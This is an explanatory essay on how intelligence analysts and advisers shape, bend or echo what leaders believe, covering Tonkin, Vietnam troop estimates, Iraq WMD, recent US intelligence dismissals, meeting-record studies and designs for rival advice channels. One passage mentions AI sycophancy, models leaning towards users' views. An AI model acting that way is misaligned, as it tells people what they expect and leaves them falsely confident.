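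Almost at the moment the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai reported that a tug would tow two damaged torpedo boats, including one that Phu Bai had named in the alert. The NSA then suggested that boats from another base had carried out the attack. Hanyok calculates that those boats would have needed to travel at nearly 70 miles an hour, 58% faster than their top speed.

Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, soon reported doubts. His ships' sonar had been picking up noise from their own sharp turns, and pilots overhead had seen no enemy boats. Johnson had nonetheless approved air strikes by 2 p.m. in Washington, and officials were looking for confirmation. At 2.33 p.m. the NSA issued a translation of what appeared to be North Vietnam's own account of the battle, in which the North Vietnamese claimed to have shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships". Defense Secretary Robert McNamara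 and the Joint Chiefs met just before five and listed five reasons to believe the attack had happened, two of which came from this translation. The order to carry out the strikes reached the Pacific command at about 7 p.m. Washington time.

The Navy post in the Philippines had translated the crucial words as "sacrificed two comrades", which probably referred to men killed on 2 August. The NSA had also joined two separate messages into one. The North Vietnamese had prepared the message for sending barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire, so someone had probably written it before there was a battle to describe. Hanyok couldn't find out why the translation changed, because the original Vietnamese text is missing.

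Fewer than ten people were handling the intercepts at NSA headquarters, on shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of the linguists were only a year or two out of language school. They weren't sure whether the message concerned that night, and decided that it did by what Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss", because the time of the intercept matched the supposed attack. One linguist recalled that nobody forced them to change any words. Pillar, who relies on Hanyok here, says they reached the conclusion the administration wanted. That may be so, but tired people who had already heard that a battle was under way could have made this mistake without a political motive.

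The case for politicization is stronger for the weeks that followed. Hanyok counts 59 intelligence products from 3 to 6 August that were relevant to the supposed attack. The NSA's official chronology, completed in October, used six of them, all of which could suggest aggressive intent. Nearly 90% of the relevant material never reached officials, including reports that North Vietnam's navy had spent the night salvaging its damaged boats. The NSA gave Senate investigators material from the same chronology in 1968 and 1975.

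Hanyok thinks the people responsible wanted to support the Navy's claim, but he found no invented evidence and no conspiracy at every level. Many officials at the CIA, the State Department and the Pentagon had doubts but kept quiet. Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, recalled that they had orders to give only the facts, without discussing how good the evidence was, and that Johnson disliked uncertainty.

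The NSA released Hanyok's study in 2005. According to the National Security Archive, the *New York Times* had reported that senior officials resisted its release because they feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq. In the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the agency's policy director, Louis Giles, called Hanyok's argument that there was no attack more convincing than earlier ones but set out to refute other parts of the study. Hanyok published a reply in 2006.

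Hanyok finds it hard to imagine the air strikes without the intercepts, so a few exhausted analysts may have affected the timing of a war without having any aim of their own. But the analysts didn't make Johnson expand the war. In June his officials had drafted a resolution giving him broad military powers, and he now got it through the Senate with only two votes against. On 18 September the crews of two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts they took for enemy boats. The military prepared another retaliatory strike, but Johnson never ordered it.

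### The missing militias

By 1967 nearly half a million American troops were in Vietnam, and Johnson's administration was telling the public that they were wearing the enemy down. The military command in Saigon put enemy strength at a little under 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who had studied captured documents, thought the true figure might be twice as high. Much of the dispute was about part-time village militias.

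The command had serious arguments for leaving the militias out of the count. Many members were old people or teenagers with few weapons, and they didn't take part in offensives. Adams replied that they laid many of the mines and booby traps that killed American soldiers. But in August General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, gave a different reason in a cable to Washington. Counting the militias would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, and he warned that the press would draw a gloomy conclusion after the command had projected an image of success for months.

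Helms's representative, George Carver, reached a settlement in Saigon that September and reported that he had "squared" the circle. The estimate that followed in November put enemy military forces at 223,000 to 248,000. It left the militias out of the total and listed political organisers separately. Pillar notes that readers had to turn to the footnotes and back pages for a fuller picture.

This is one of the clearer cases of direct pressure succeeding, and it happened when Rovner's model predicts it would. But some of the pressure came from another adviser, the military command, which supplied many of the figures by which the president and the public judged its performance. The command prevailed over the CIA partly because its figures suited the White House. General William Westmoreland, who led the command, always denied intending to deceive anyone. He sued CBS over a 1982 documentary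 that accused him of deception, and dropped the case in 1985 before the jury reached a verdict.

Johnson had some warning, because Helms sent him the estimate with a covering note saying that it was sensitive and that the new figures differed from earlier ones. Members of Congress and the public, who mostly heard the headline number, were easier to mislead. At the end of January 1968 communist forces attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive, which many Americans found hard to reconcile with the reports of progress.

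### Iraq's weapons

In 2002 Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, argued that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. After the invasion in March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. In an essay published by FPRI, an American foreign policy institute, Rovner argues that intelligence agencies' estimates became more alarming because leaders in both countries needed public support for a war.

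He dates the change to the summer of 2002. Analysts already suspected that Iraq had kept some weapons, but until then they had been open about how little they knew. Officials then began asking the same questions repeatedly, and some analysts concluded that the officials wanted particular answers. On 1 October the CIA delivered to Congress a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgement on a subject. It put Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tons, although no earlier estimate had gone above 100. The new upper limit was based on the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War, not on new information. The estimate also contained the first definite statement that Iraq possessed biological weapons.

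Three days later the CIA published an unclassified version that omitted phrases such as "we judge" and showed little disagreement among the agencies. In London, Blair's staff knew of gaps in the evidence behind the government's dossier. One of them suggested issuing it in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, Britain's senior body for intelligence assessments, to interest the media.

In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that it had found no evidence that officials tried to coerce, influence or pressure analysts into changing their judgements on Iraq's weapons, including during Vice President Dick Cheney's visits to the CIA. The WMD Commission, a presidential panel led by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb, reported in March 2005 that all the analysts it interviewed said political pressure had never made them change a judgement. The commission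 added that the analysts' working environment hadn't encouraged scepticism. In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry reported in 2016 that it had found no evidence that Tony Blair's office improperly influenced the text of the government's dossier on Iraq's weapons.

These findings are strong evidence against blatant pressure on analysts, but weaker evidence against analysts anticipating what policymakers wanted to hear. Analysts may not notice themselves doing this, and admitting it would mean admitting a lack of integrity. Several Democrats on the Senate committee added that the CIA's ombudsman had described the administration's "hammering" on Iraq as harder than any he had seen in 32 years. The WMD Commission also had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence they received, as it explained in a passage quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities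 of the United States*.

There is also good evidence against Rovner. The CIA had decided by April 2001, more than a year before the campaign for war, that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were probably meant for enriching uranium. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the invasion also believed that Iraq had kept some weapons. The administration pushed hardest for a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but CIA analysts resisted that claim most. If pressure determined their conclusions, they should have given way there first. Pillar replies that the fight over al-Qaeda made them less willing to have another, and that the belief in Iraqi weapons was so widespread that few people thought to question it.

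Pressure therefore probably didn't create the belief that Iraq had weapons. More plausibly, it made analysts less willing to express doubt or think again. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no sign of a revived programme, yet neither country's agencies seriously reconsidered. Rovner suggests that publishing their conclusions had made it embarrassing to withdraw them. Selective use of intelligence is easier to establish. In 2008 the Senate committee, over the objections of most of its Republicans, found that the intelligence hadn't supported the administration's statements about a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

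### The president's daily briefs

Bush could form an impression of Iraq from the President's Daily Brief, a short collection of intelligence articles, without reading a 90-page estimate. The WMD Commission, which saw only a limited selection of these articles, judged that they probably conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified. Some headlines were more alarming than the text beneath them. Some articles used information from a known fabricator months after the agencies had warned about him. Others attributed a claim to several sources when it relied very heavily on one.

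The commission also criticised the "drumbeat of repetition", which gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources. Suppose a president thinks there is a 50% chance that Iraq has a certain weapon, and that each report is right 80% of the time. One report that Iraq has it should raise her confidence to 80%, and three independent reports that agree should raise it to about 98%. But if all three repeat the same source, she should stay at 80%, and she will become far too confident if she doesn't know they share a source.

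A leader's own questions can lead to repeated coverage of a subject. When an official asked the briefer a follow-up question, the answer usually came as another article in the same format. One person's interest could therefore produce many articles, which made the subject seem important to other readers. Robb said senior officials read the brief only to find out what would drive the president's schedule that day, according to UPI (2005).

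The White House (2005) defended itself by quoting the commission's criticism of the daily briefs. The commission had found them, if anything, more alarmist than the estimate given to Congress, but not "markedly different" in substance. This finding helps to answer the charge that Bush withheld reassuring intelligence from Congress, but it doesn't settle whether his interest in Iraq helped make the intelligence alarmist.

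### Dismissals and cuts since 2025

In January 2025 Stephen Miller, then Trump's deputy chief of staff, asked for an assessment of whether Venezuela's government directed the gang Tren de Aragua. The National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of the 18 American intelligence agencies, concluded in February that it most likely didn't. On 15 March Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law, to deport people accused of belonging to the gang. His legal case relied on the link that the council had judged unlikely. Within days the *New York Times* reported the council's conclusion.

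CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* uses leaked emails to reconstruct what happened next. On 24 March Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the National Intelligence Council to "rethink" the assessment and reflect "basic common sense". On 3 April he asked for a rewrite so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president. The new version, dated 7 April, kept the main conclusion. The FBI partly dissented because it gave more weight to interviews with detained migrants.

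The sequence fits Rovner's model well, since the known requests for changes came only after the president had publicly committed himself and met opposition. The requests could also have been innocent. CSIS notes that new interviews had become available since February, and that policymakers often and properly ask analysts to look again. These reasons do not easily explain Kent's concern about who might use the document against the president. Gabbard's office called the *Times* report on the emails "false and fabricated".

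In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said that they opposed Trump and that she was ending the politicization of intelligence, but it offered no examples (Klepper, 2025, *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief*). She also moved the staff who prepare the daily brief out of the CIA and into her own office's buildings.

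In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency had preliminarily assessed that the American strikes on Iran that June set back the country's nuclear programme by only a few months. Associated Press' *Hegseth fires general whose agency's intel assessment of U.S. strikes on Iran* reports that the assessment angered Trump, who insisted the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. Officials gave "loss of confidence" as the reason for the dismissal, according to Newser's *Hegseth Fires Top Pentagon Intelligence Official* (2025). The timing suggests a link, but there is no proof in this case or the council's that an unwelcome assessment caused the dismissal.

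Gabbard resigned in June 2026. Her former office, under acting director Bill Pulte, soon fired six people and sent 45 back to their home agencies. A source told CBS News these employees had no tasks or outdated ones. On 28 July Pulte announced a fifth round of dismissals and a staff cut of about 30% within weeks, which could affect more than 300 people (Sakellariadis and Svirnovskiy (2026), in *Pulte boasts about dramatic ODNI cuts*). He said the agencies must serve the American people and not a "bloated and corrupt elite class". Jay Clayton became director in August.

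Rivalry between agencies may have caused some of the damage. Banco and Landay (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, report that the CIA stopped co-writing the council's assessments in 2025 during a dispute with Gabbard's office. Five current and former officials told them that none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran. Three others said that some analysts now avoid writing anything that conflicts with the White House's views, for fear of retaliation.

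The CIA says it "participates fully" in the council's work and the daily brief. Gabbard's former office says the number of assessments has stayed close to historic levels, and a US official credits Clayton with recognising the council's value. Another official told Banco and Landay that the CIA had started co-writing some assessments again in recent months. Many of the critics are former officials, and at least one lost her job under Trump. But Congress could check the number of joint assessments, though it would find little evidence of any papers that analysts were too frightened to write.

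### Leaders who hear their own views back

By the counterfactual test, a president has power over analysts who adjust their work to suit her, and they have little over her. Pillar adds that leaders with strong preferences are unlikely to change course regardless of the intelligence. On this evidence, politicization mostly supports the view that leaders stay in charge, and it gives them more power over legislators and voters who can't see the underlying reports.

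A leader who is in charge can still be badly misled if she makes her view known, her analysts lean towards it, and she takes their reports as independent confirmation. Pillar calls this "self-inflicted delusion". AI researchers worry that AI models similarly lean towards their users' views, a tendency they call sycophancy.

Suppose again that a president thinks a threat is as likely as not. Analysts with no stake in the answer report a threat in 80% of cases where there is one and 20% of cases where there isn't. When they report one, she should be 80% confident that it is real. Now suppose the analysts know she expects a threat and decide doubtful cases in favour of one, so that they report a threat in 95% of cases where there is one and 60% of cases where there isn't. The same report should now make her only 61% confident, but if she doesn't realise they are doing this, she will still be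 80% confident. The minister in Crawford and Sobel's model could allow for her agency's bias because she knew what the agency wanted, whereas this president would have to allow for the effect of her own expectations on what the analysts report.

Unwelcome reports, by contrast, deserve more attention than usual. If the same analysts tell her there is no threat, the chance that one exists falls to about 11%, compared with 20% if they had no reason to please her. The reverse is true if the analysts lean against her, which is roughly what Gabbard's office alleged about Collins and Langan-Riekhof. A president can't always tell which way her analysts lean. But if she dismisses those who bring unwelcome news, the ones who remain have more reason to lean her way, and she learns less from their agreement.

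## How much do advisers change what leaders decide?

If intelligence analysts bend their reports to suit a president, other advisers may do the same, so that their advice mostly reflects what the president already thinks. Political scientists made this argument about advisers in general more than fifty years ago. Others have since studied records of thousands of White House meetings to check whether decisions depended on who gave the advice.

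### The president picks the players

By the early 1970s, many scholars explained American foreign policy as the result of bargaining between government departments. The best-known statement was Graham Allison's book on the Cuban missile crisis, *Essence of Decision* (1971). In this view, officials defend their own department's interests, so that "where you stand depends upon where you sit", and the president is one player among several.

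Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, replied, "The President chooses most of the important players and sets the rules." Presidents appoint people who share their values, or at least share them more than randomly chosen candidates would. Those who keep disagreeing eventually lose their jobs. The president also decides who gets heard. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy relied heavily on his brother Robert, whose post as attorney general gave him no claim to be involved.

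After a missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, Kennedy's advisers decided to bomb an anti-aircraft base, but he vetoed the attack. Biden blocked a Japanese company from buying US Steel in January 2025, although most of his senior foreign policy advisers reportedly objected, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *A team of rivals empowers a president*.

The political scientist Robert Art made a similar case against Allison in 1973. He thought that domestic politics and the convictions shared by a generation of officials often explained decisions better than the posts those officials held.

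Krasner also worried that blaming the bureaucracy gave leaders an excuse for failures such as Vietnam, because voters have no reason to punish a president who was never in control. His worry is a good reason to want presidents to be in control, but it isn't evidence that they are.

Krasner conceded that some options never reach the president, and that the president considers others only briefly. He thought this happened only when the president wasn't paying attention, and that presidents choose what to pay attention to. A president who cares about an issue can demand alternatives from several departments, or set up a staff whose only interest is keeping his confidence. Krasner's example was the staff Nixon created under Kissinger, but it made Nixon more dependent on Kissinger. The filtering of options also matters more than Krasner allowed, because a president can't take an interest in an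 option he has never heard of, and he often learns from his advisers which issues deserve his attention.

Parts of this argument can be tested. If presidents surround themselves with people who think as they do, the advisers in one administration should resemble each other and seldom argue. Decisions should also follow the president's views regardless of which advisers are present.

### Estimating who was a hawk

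Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, tested these predictions on the records of 2,685 American foreign policy meetings between 1947 and 1988. A total of 1,134 people spoke at the meetings, which took place under eight presidents from Truman to Reagan. Of the meetings, 791 were formal sessions of the National Security Council, and the other 1,894 were informal, ranging from a president talking to one adviser to gatherings of dozens.

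The researchers estimated how hawkish each speaker was, meaning how ready to see force as effective and justified, using a 1976 survey of 2,119 American foreign policy leaders. The survey asked questions such as whether the country should use force to stop the spread of communism. The researchers didn't rely on what speakers recommended in the meetings, because that was part of what they wanted to explain. They modeled how the survey answers varied with age, sex, education, party, and military or diplomatic service, then used the same characteristics to give each speaker a score between 0 and 1. Because Democrats grew more dovish during the Cold War and Republicans more hawkish, they adjusted senior officials' scores for the period in which they served.

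These scores are rough. The study's appendix, *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023), tests the model on survey respondents whose answers weren't used to build it, and finds a correlation of 0.53 between predicted and actual hawkishness. The model explains a little over a quarter of the variation in hawkishness between people, and it makes strong hawks and strong doves look more moderate than they are. If a president passed over a hawkish general for a dovish one with a similar career, the scores would not show the difference.

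However, because the scores are based on biography, they do not change when an adviser tells the president what he wants to hear. They therefore largely avoid the problem of analysts who anticipate their superiors' wishes.

### The same president with different advisers

In a sample of 258 meetings, presidents asked for information, ideas or a recommendation about a third of the times they spoke. Advisers disagreed in 15% of their contributions and presidents in 10% of theirs, and 64% of the meetings included some debate. Jost and colleagues accept that some of the presidents' questions may have been for show. A president can also exclude a critic, as Lyndon Johnson did in 1965 when he kept his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of discussions of Vietnam after Humphrey opposed escalating the war.

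Most presidents heard from both hawks and doves. Differences between administrations accounted for only 4% to 18% of the variation in advisers' hawkishness, which counts against Krasner's claim that presidents choose advisers who share their values, at least on the use of force. Hawks and doves also gave different advice. In a separate sample of 425 meetings, a speaker more hawkish than 80% of the others was 72% more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than one more hawkish than only 20%.

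The researchers then checked whether the decisions differed too. Coders found 950 decisions aimed at adversaries and classed 702 as conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force, and 248 as cooperative. For each meeting, the researchers averaged the advisers' scores, leaving out the president and giving more weight to people who spoke more often.

Two analyses accounted for differences between presidents. One included the president's hawkishness score. The other compared each meeting only with others under the same president, so that a generally belligerent president couldn't account for the result. Both also controlled for the topics discussed, the number of people present, their departments and American power at the time.

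The first analysis predicts about 14 conflictual decisions per 100 meetings with the most dovish set of advisers and 42 with the most hawkish. The estimated effect of advisers is almost the same in the second analysis. This comparison comes close to the counterfactual test of power.

The president's own hawkishness seemed to make almost no difference. Going from the most dovish president to the most hawkish raised the predicted number of conflictual decisions per 100 meetings only from 26 to 28. This doesn't show that presidents don't matter, because there were only eight of them and one unusual president could distort the result. Presidencies also differed in ways the hawkishness scores don't capture. Of Truman's decisions about adversaries, 86% were conflictual, compared with 36% of Ford's. That difference could reflect changes in the Cold War, the change of president, or both.

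### Formal and informal meetings

The threefold difference is between the two extremes. The table shows what the estimates in the appendix imply for a rise of 0.1 in the advisers' average score, which is about a quarter of the distance between those extremes, with the president's hawkishness held constant.

| Meetings | Change in conflictual decisions when advisers' average score rises by 0.1 | 95% confidence interval |
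|---|---|---|
| All | 35% more | 12% to 62% more |
| Formal | 60% more | 21% to 113% more |
| Informal | 3% fewer | 27% fewer to 30% more |

In informal meetings, the advisers' effect appears in a simpler analysis but disappears once the researchers account for who attended and for conditions at the time. The president's own hawkishness does matter in these meetings on one of the study's two measures, conflictual decisions minus cooperative ones. Krasner would expect both results, since presidents have the most freedom to choose who attends informal meetings.

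Other explanations are possible. Informal meetings made up 71% of all meetings but produced only 203 of the 702 conflictual decisions, which makes any effect harder to detect. Advisers may also have persuaded a president privately before he announced his decision at a formal meeting.

Formal meetings are the better test in one respect, because law and routine partly fix who attends. Jost and colleagues also ran an analysis without the meetings, comparing the average hawkishness of the Council's senior members each month with the number of new military disputes involving the United States. They again found more conflict when the advisers were more hawkish. A president can't produce that result by inviting hawks to a particular meeting, though he could still produce it through his appointments.

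### What an adviser's department predicts

Robert Schub, one of the four researchers, looked at departments in a separate 2022 study. He analysed 5,404 contributions from 176 speakers on 61 occasions between the Eisenhower and Carter presidencies when a president and his advisers considered using force.

State Department officials talked more about an adversary's politics, such as rival factions or its willingness to keep fighting. Defense Department officials and the Joint Chiefs talked more about weapons and troops. In a crisis, advice from Defense and the Joint Chiefs was mainly political in 21% of cases. The State Department's advice was more than twice as likely to be mainly political, even when Schub compared them within the same crisis. The difference was less reliable when he compared the State Department with all other agencies combined.

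State Department officials also used about 12% more words expressing uncertainty, such as "possibility" or "approximately", than Defense officials did. Schub attributes this mostly to the subjects they discussed, since officials can use satellites and spy planes to count missiles but not to observe a government's resolve. Before American troops went into the Dominican Republic in 1965, Defense officials were confident that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the country. A State Department official warned that nobody yet knew which side the troops outside the capital would take.

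However, officials' departments didn't predict what they urged the president to do. Civilians from the Defense Department took the more aggressive position in 30% of the crises, and those from the State Department did in 25%. There was no real difference in the rest. Individuals also changed sides. In 1969 William Rogers, the secretary of state, opposed bombing Cambodia, while Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, approved. Three years later Laird opposed using B-52 bombers against industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers accepted it.

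Krasner was therefore right that a post doesn't determine a person's advice, at least among civilians in a crisis. But that doesn't mean the president is in control. If departments know different things, a president who leaves one out may lose information that the others don't have. Schub thinks George W. Bush heard too little about what might go wrong after the invasion of Iraq partly because he had sidelined the State Department. But Schub's study measures what advisers told presidents, not what presidents came to believe.

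### Which advisers get their way

An average for a group of advisers can hide large differences in their influence. In an October 2023 talk, *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Schub described research into which advisers get their way. The researchers recorded individual recommendations in a random sample of meetings from the same period. Hawks got their way more often, and so did advisers who prepared more, but these were different people. Greater experience and better social connections didn't seem to help.

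Schub attributes the hawks' success to deference from others, especially conservative leaders who admire the qualities they associate with hawkishness. If so, a hawk's influence depends partly on the president's own tastes. The finding about preparation fits better with Weber's picture of the trained official and the amateur. But advisers may prepare hardest when they already expect to win, in which case preparation would influence decisions less than it appears to.

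Jost and colleagues found that hawkish advisers had about as much effect on experienced presidents as on inexperienced ones. This is surprising, because decades of foreign policy experience should make a president harder to influence.

### Crises and the president's time

Krasner's argument depends on the president paying attention, so it matters what presidents pay attention to. Snyder (2025) compiled the agendas of all 1,010 National Security Council meetings that presidents held between September 1947 and January 1993. The agendas contained 2,738 items, or fewer than three per meeting on average.

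At least one international crisis was under way during 901 of these meetings, but participants discussed a current crisis in only 236 of them. Those 236 meetings covered, on average, 0.6 fewer other topics than meetings that didn't take up a crisis, after allowing for the president, the year of his term and conditions at home and abroad. That adds up to about 141 topics that might otherwise have reached the president.

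The size of the loss depends on which meetings are compared. Before any such adjustments, meetings that discussed a crisis covered an average of 2.2 other topics. That was the same as the average for meetings held when there was no crisis anywhere, but lower than the 2.6 for meetings that took place during a crisis and didn't discuss it.

Snyder treats the agenda as the president's own, and politics influenced it, with presidents discussing more crises when their party controlled Congress. But a president who spends the meeting on a crisis has less time for everything else, which in Aghion and Tirole's model would leave more real authority to subordinates. Snyder's data don't establish whether that happened. A topic that dropped off the agenda may have gone to officials, waited for the next meeting, or come up in an informal meeting, which he didn't count.

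### Advice that left no record

Meeting records contain what people said, so they can't reveal a paper that someone held back or an option that nobody mentioned. If every adviser has read the same slanted summary, hawks and doves will argue about it sincerely and the record will look like a healthy debate. Cheney's private lunch with Bush in November 2001 would hardly appear in a collection of meeting records.

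The available records are also uneven. State Department historians chose which informal meetings to publish, and they favoured important events. Many Council records from the Carter and Reagan years were still secret, and the collection includes only four informal meetings under Reagan. Eisenhower, who liked formal procedure, accounts for 417 of the 950 decisions. The count also gives a protest and an air strike equal weight, as one conflictual decision each.

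A more serious difficulty is that presidents choose their advisers. *Foreign Policy Appointments* models appointments as a strategic choice leaders make with future crises in mind. Comparing meetings under the same president controls for his fixed traits, but not for changes in his views. A president who has decided to confront an adversary may start appointing hawks or ask them to speak more. Decisions would then become more conflictual as hawks talked more, even if the hawks persuaded nobody. Controlling for the topic of the meeting reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

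Other errors, such as random mistakes in the hawkishness scores, would tend to make the advisers' effect look smaller than it was. The main analysis may also understate the effect because it covers only what advisers said in meetings. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues note in *The Role of Advisors* that advisers also exert influence by controlling agendas and applying political pressure. These data cannot show whether the errors that understate the effect are larger than those that overstate it.

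### How much influence the evidence supports

Estimates of the effect of a moderate change in who gives the advice range from no detectable effect in informal meetings to about 60% more conflictual decisions in formal ones. Even the larger figure describes a tendency across many decisions, most of them far less dramatic than going to war, so a president could still overrule everyone on something he cares about, as Kennedy did over the base in Cuba. That figure is much harder to reconcile with the claim that advice only reflects what the leader already thinks, unless presidents chose their hawks and doves to suit decisions they had already made.

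The range may not apply to other governments. Clark, Dolan and Jost (2025) argue in *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* that the way officials influence decisions depends on how centralised decision-making is and how leaders select the people around them. Jost and colleagues expect advisers to matter less where a ruler can punish disagreement severely, because few people will say what they think. Such a ruler may still depend heavily on whoever controls what reaches him, as the Tianqi Emperor did, but nobody has yet measured that kind of influence across many decisions.

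## Which safeguards have kept advisers in check?

Jost and colleagues point out that leaders can limit their advisers' influence through the way they design their decision-making. Rulers have tried this for centuries, usually by making sure they have more than one person to inform them on a subject.

### Roosevelt's rival channels

Franklin Roosevelt, president from 1933 to 1945, often gave two people overlapping jobs without telling either where the boundary lay. They had to bring their disputes to him, and each brought facts that the other would have left out. In *Presidential Power*, the political scientist Richard Neustadt quotes an aide who worked for days on a question for Roosevelt and then found that the president already knew the answer, along with something the aide had missed. Roosevelt didn't usually say where he had heard it. The aide couldn't tell which facts the president could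 check, so he became careful about all of them.

The method caused conflict between officials. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, and Harry Hopkins, who ran work relief, fought for years over public works money. During the war, Vice President Henry Wallace and the commerce secretary, Jesse Jones, both had a say in buying raw materials abroad. Their quarrel reached the newspapers in June 1943, and the next month Roosevelt took the work away from both of them.

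*Foreign-Policy Advising* (Haney, 2005) describes a well-known classification that divides advisory arrangements into competitive systems, formal hierarchies and collegial teams. Roosevelt's is the standard example of a competitive system. Haney found that presidents built hybrids of the three in foreign crises. Few of them have been as willing as Roosevelt to manage disputes among their advisers.

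### Sealed memorials

Under the Ming dynasty, grand secretaries and eunuchs stood between the emperor and the officials who wrote to him. In the 1690s the Kangxi Emperor, of the Qing dynasty that followed, began asking a few trusted men in the provinces to write to him directly. They sealed their reports before sending them to the palace. The emperor opened them himself, wrote comments on them in red ink and sent them back.

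His son, the Yongzheng Emperor, who ruled from 1722 to 1735, extended this privilege to more than a thousand officials and gave some of them locked boxes for their reports. A governor couldn't know which of his colleagues were also writing, or what they said about him, so it was risky to hide a bad harvest or a corrupt subordinate.

Yongzheng answered dozens of these reports on a busy day, and he came to rely on a small group of confidential advisers. Under his successor, the Qianlong Emperor, this group grew into the Grand Council, which read the reports and drafted many of the replies. Its members became gatekeepers in a channel built to avoid them, much as Schmitt would have expected. The historian Beatrice Bartlett traces this change in *Monarchs and Ministers*.

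The seals also did not protect the emperor from his own expectations. In 1768 rumours spread that sorcerers were stealing people's souls by cutting off the ends of their braids. Philip Kuhn describes in *Soulstealers* how Qianlong suspected sedition and scolded his governors for reporting too little. They then reported arrests and confessions, some of which they had obtained by torture. His grand councillors questioned the prisoners again and found that their stories were not credible, and he called off the hunt that autumn.

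### When a second adviser adds information

Qianlong had many correspondents, but they all wanted to satisfy him. Economists have worked out more exactly when an extra adviser helps. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan have Crawford and Sobel's minister consult two experts, one after the other. Both experts know the truth, and the second hears the first one's advice.

If both experts want a bigger budget than the decision maker does, she can do just as well by listening only to the less biased one, because an expert who hears the other exaggerate has no reason to correct it. If one wants 5 million more than she does and the other wants 5 million less, she does better by consulting both. They still don't tell her everything, but Krishna and Morgan show that a further round of rebuttal between the experts may bring out the whole truth.

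Two agencies with the same bias can still be useful if they report separately. Suppose both want 5 million more than the true need, which is 40 million, and the minister always follows the lower of their two figures. If one agency reports 40, the other can't get more by claiming 45 and would lose by claiming less than 40, so it may as well tell the truth. But if the agencies talk beforehand, they can both report 45 and get the budget they want.

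*Competition in Persuasion* (Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica, 2017) deals with advisers who choose what to investigate, like the prosecutor in their earlier example. Suppose a defence lawyer who wants as many acquittals as possible can order any investigation that the prosecutor can. While guilt is uncertain, the defence has a reason to look further if the judge would convict, and the prosecutor has a reason to if she would acquit. They stop only when she knows the truth, so she decides all 100 cases correctly instead of 70. A second prosecutor would have no reason to add to the first one's investigation, so with two prosecutors she might still decide only 70 correctly.

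Gentzkow and Kamenica's general result is that adding advisers, or making their aims less alike, tends to increase what the principal learns and can't reduce it. They assume that advisers act at the same time and that each can build freely on what the others' investigations would reveal. Fei Li and Peter Norman showed in 2018 that the result can fail without these assumptions, such as when advisers report in turn.

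A second adviser adds information if he knows something the first doesn't, or if he wants something different and can expose what the first left out. If he has the same facts and aims as the first, he only makes the first one's advice look confirmed, and the same could be true of a second AI model. Schub found in *Informing the Leader* that officials in different American departments specialise in different subjects, which goes some way towards ensuring that they know different things.

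### Multiple advocacy

George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, sought to turn the rivalry between departments into a balanced debate. Under multiple advocacy, advisers with different views argue before the president, and a neutral manager runs the process. The president has to make sure that someone speaks for each serious option and make up for differences in the advocates' resources, such as expertise, staff, bargaining skill, access to the president and allies in Congress. Evening out these resources resembles the condition in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model that the defence can investigate as freely as the prosecutor.

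The manager also has to catch failures in the process before they affect the decision. George lists nine, drawn from American decisions about whether to intervene abroad or escalate a conflict. In one, advisers settle their differences privately and present the president with a unanimous recommendation. In another, only the supporters of a plan have examined its assumptions. In a third, nobody will argue for an unpopular option.

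Biological weapons are an example of the last problem. Only the Army really wanted them, but neither the secretary of state nor the secretary of defense would accept the political consequences of recommending a change, so the question never reached the president. In 1969 Kissinger's new system of ordering studies brought it to Nixon, who renounced the weapons. George takes this account from the political scientist I. M. Destler. It suggests that a manager who controls the agenda can use that control to give the president more options.

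A 1965 experiment by Joseph Bower gave George some further support. Bower had 58 three-person committees of business students decide how to invest a company's money. Conflict between members' goals could help them solve the problem but made it harder for them to agree. George pointed out that these committees had no leader. A president who hears the argument and then decides alone might get the better analysis without the deadlock.

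However, a good debate can't supply missing facts. In spring 1954 Eisenhower's advisers argued over whether to bomb the Vietnamese forces besieging a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. George considered this debate unusually vigorous and effective, and Eisenhower did not order the bombing. Yet George found that none of the participants had an adequate analysis of the situation. The best study, by the Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, seems to have arrived after Eisenhower had made up his mind.

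Destler (1972), in *Multiple Advocacy*, objected that George had defined the manager's job carefully but given little thought to where the manager would get the power to do it. George's example of a manager with a well-defined role was Robert Cutler, one of Eisenhower's aides, but Destler thought Cutler had far less influence than the role required. An official strong enough to make Cabinet members argue fairly would probably need to be close to the president and trusted by him, and such a person is hard to keep neutral.

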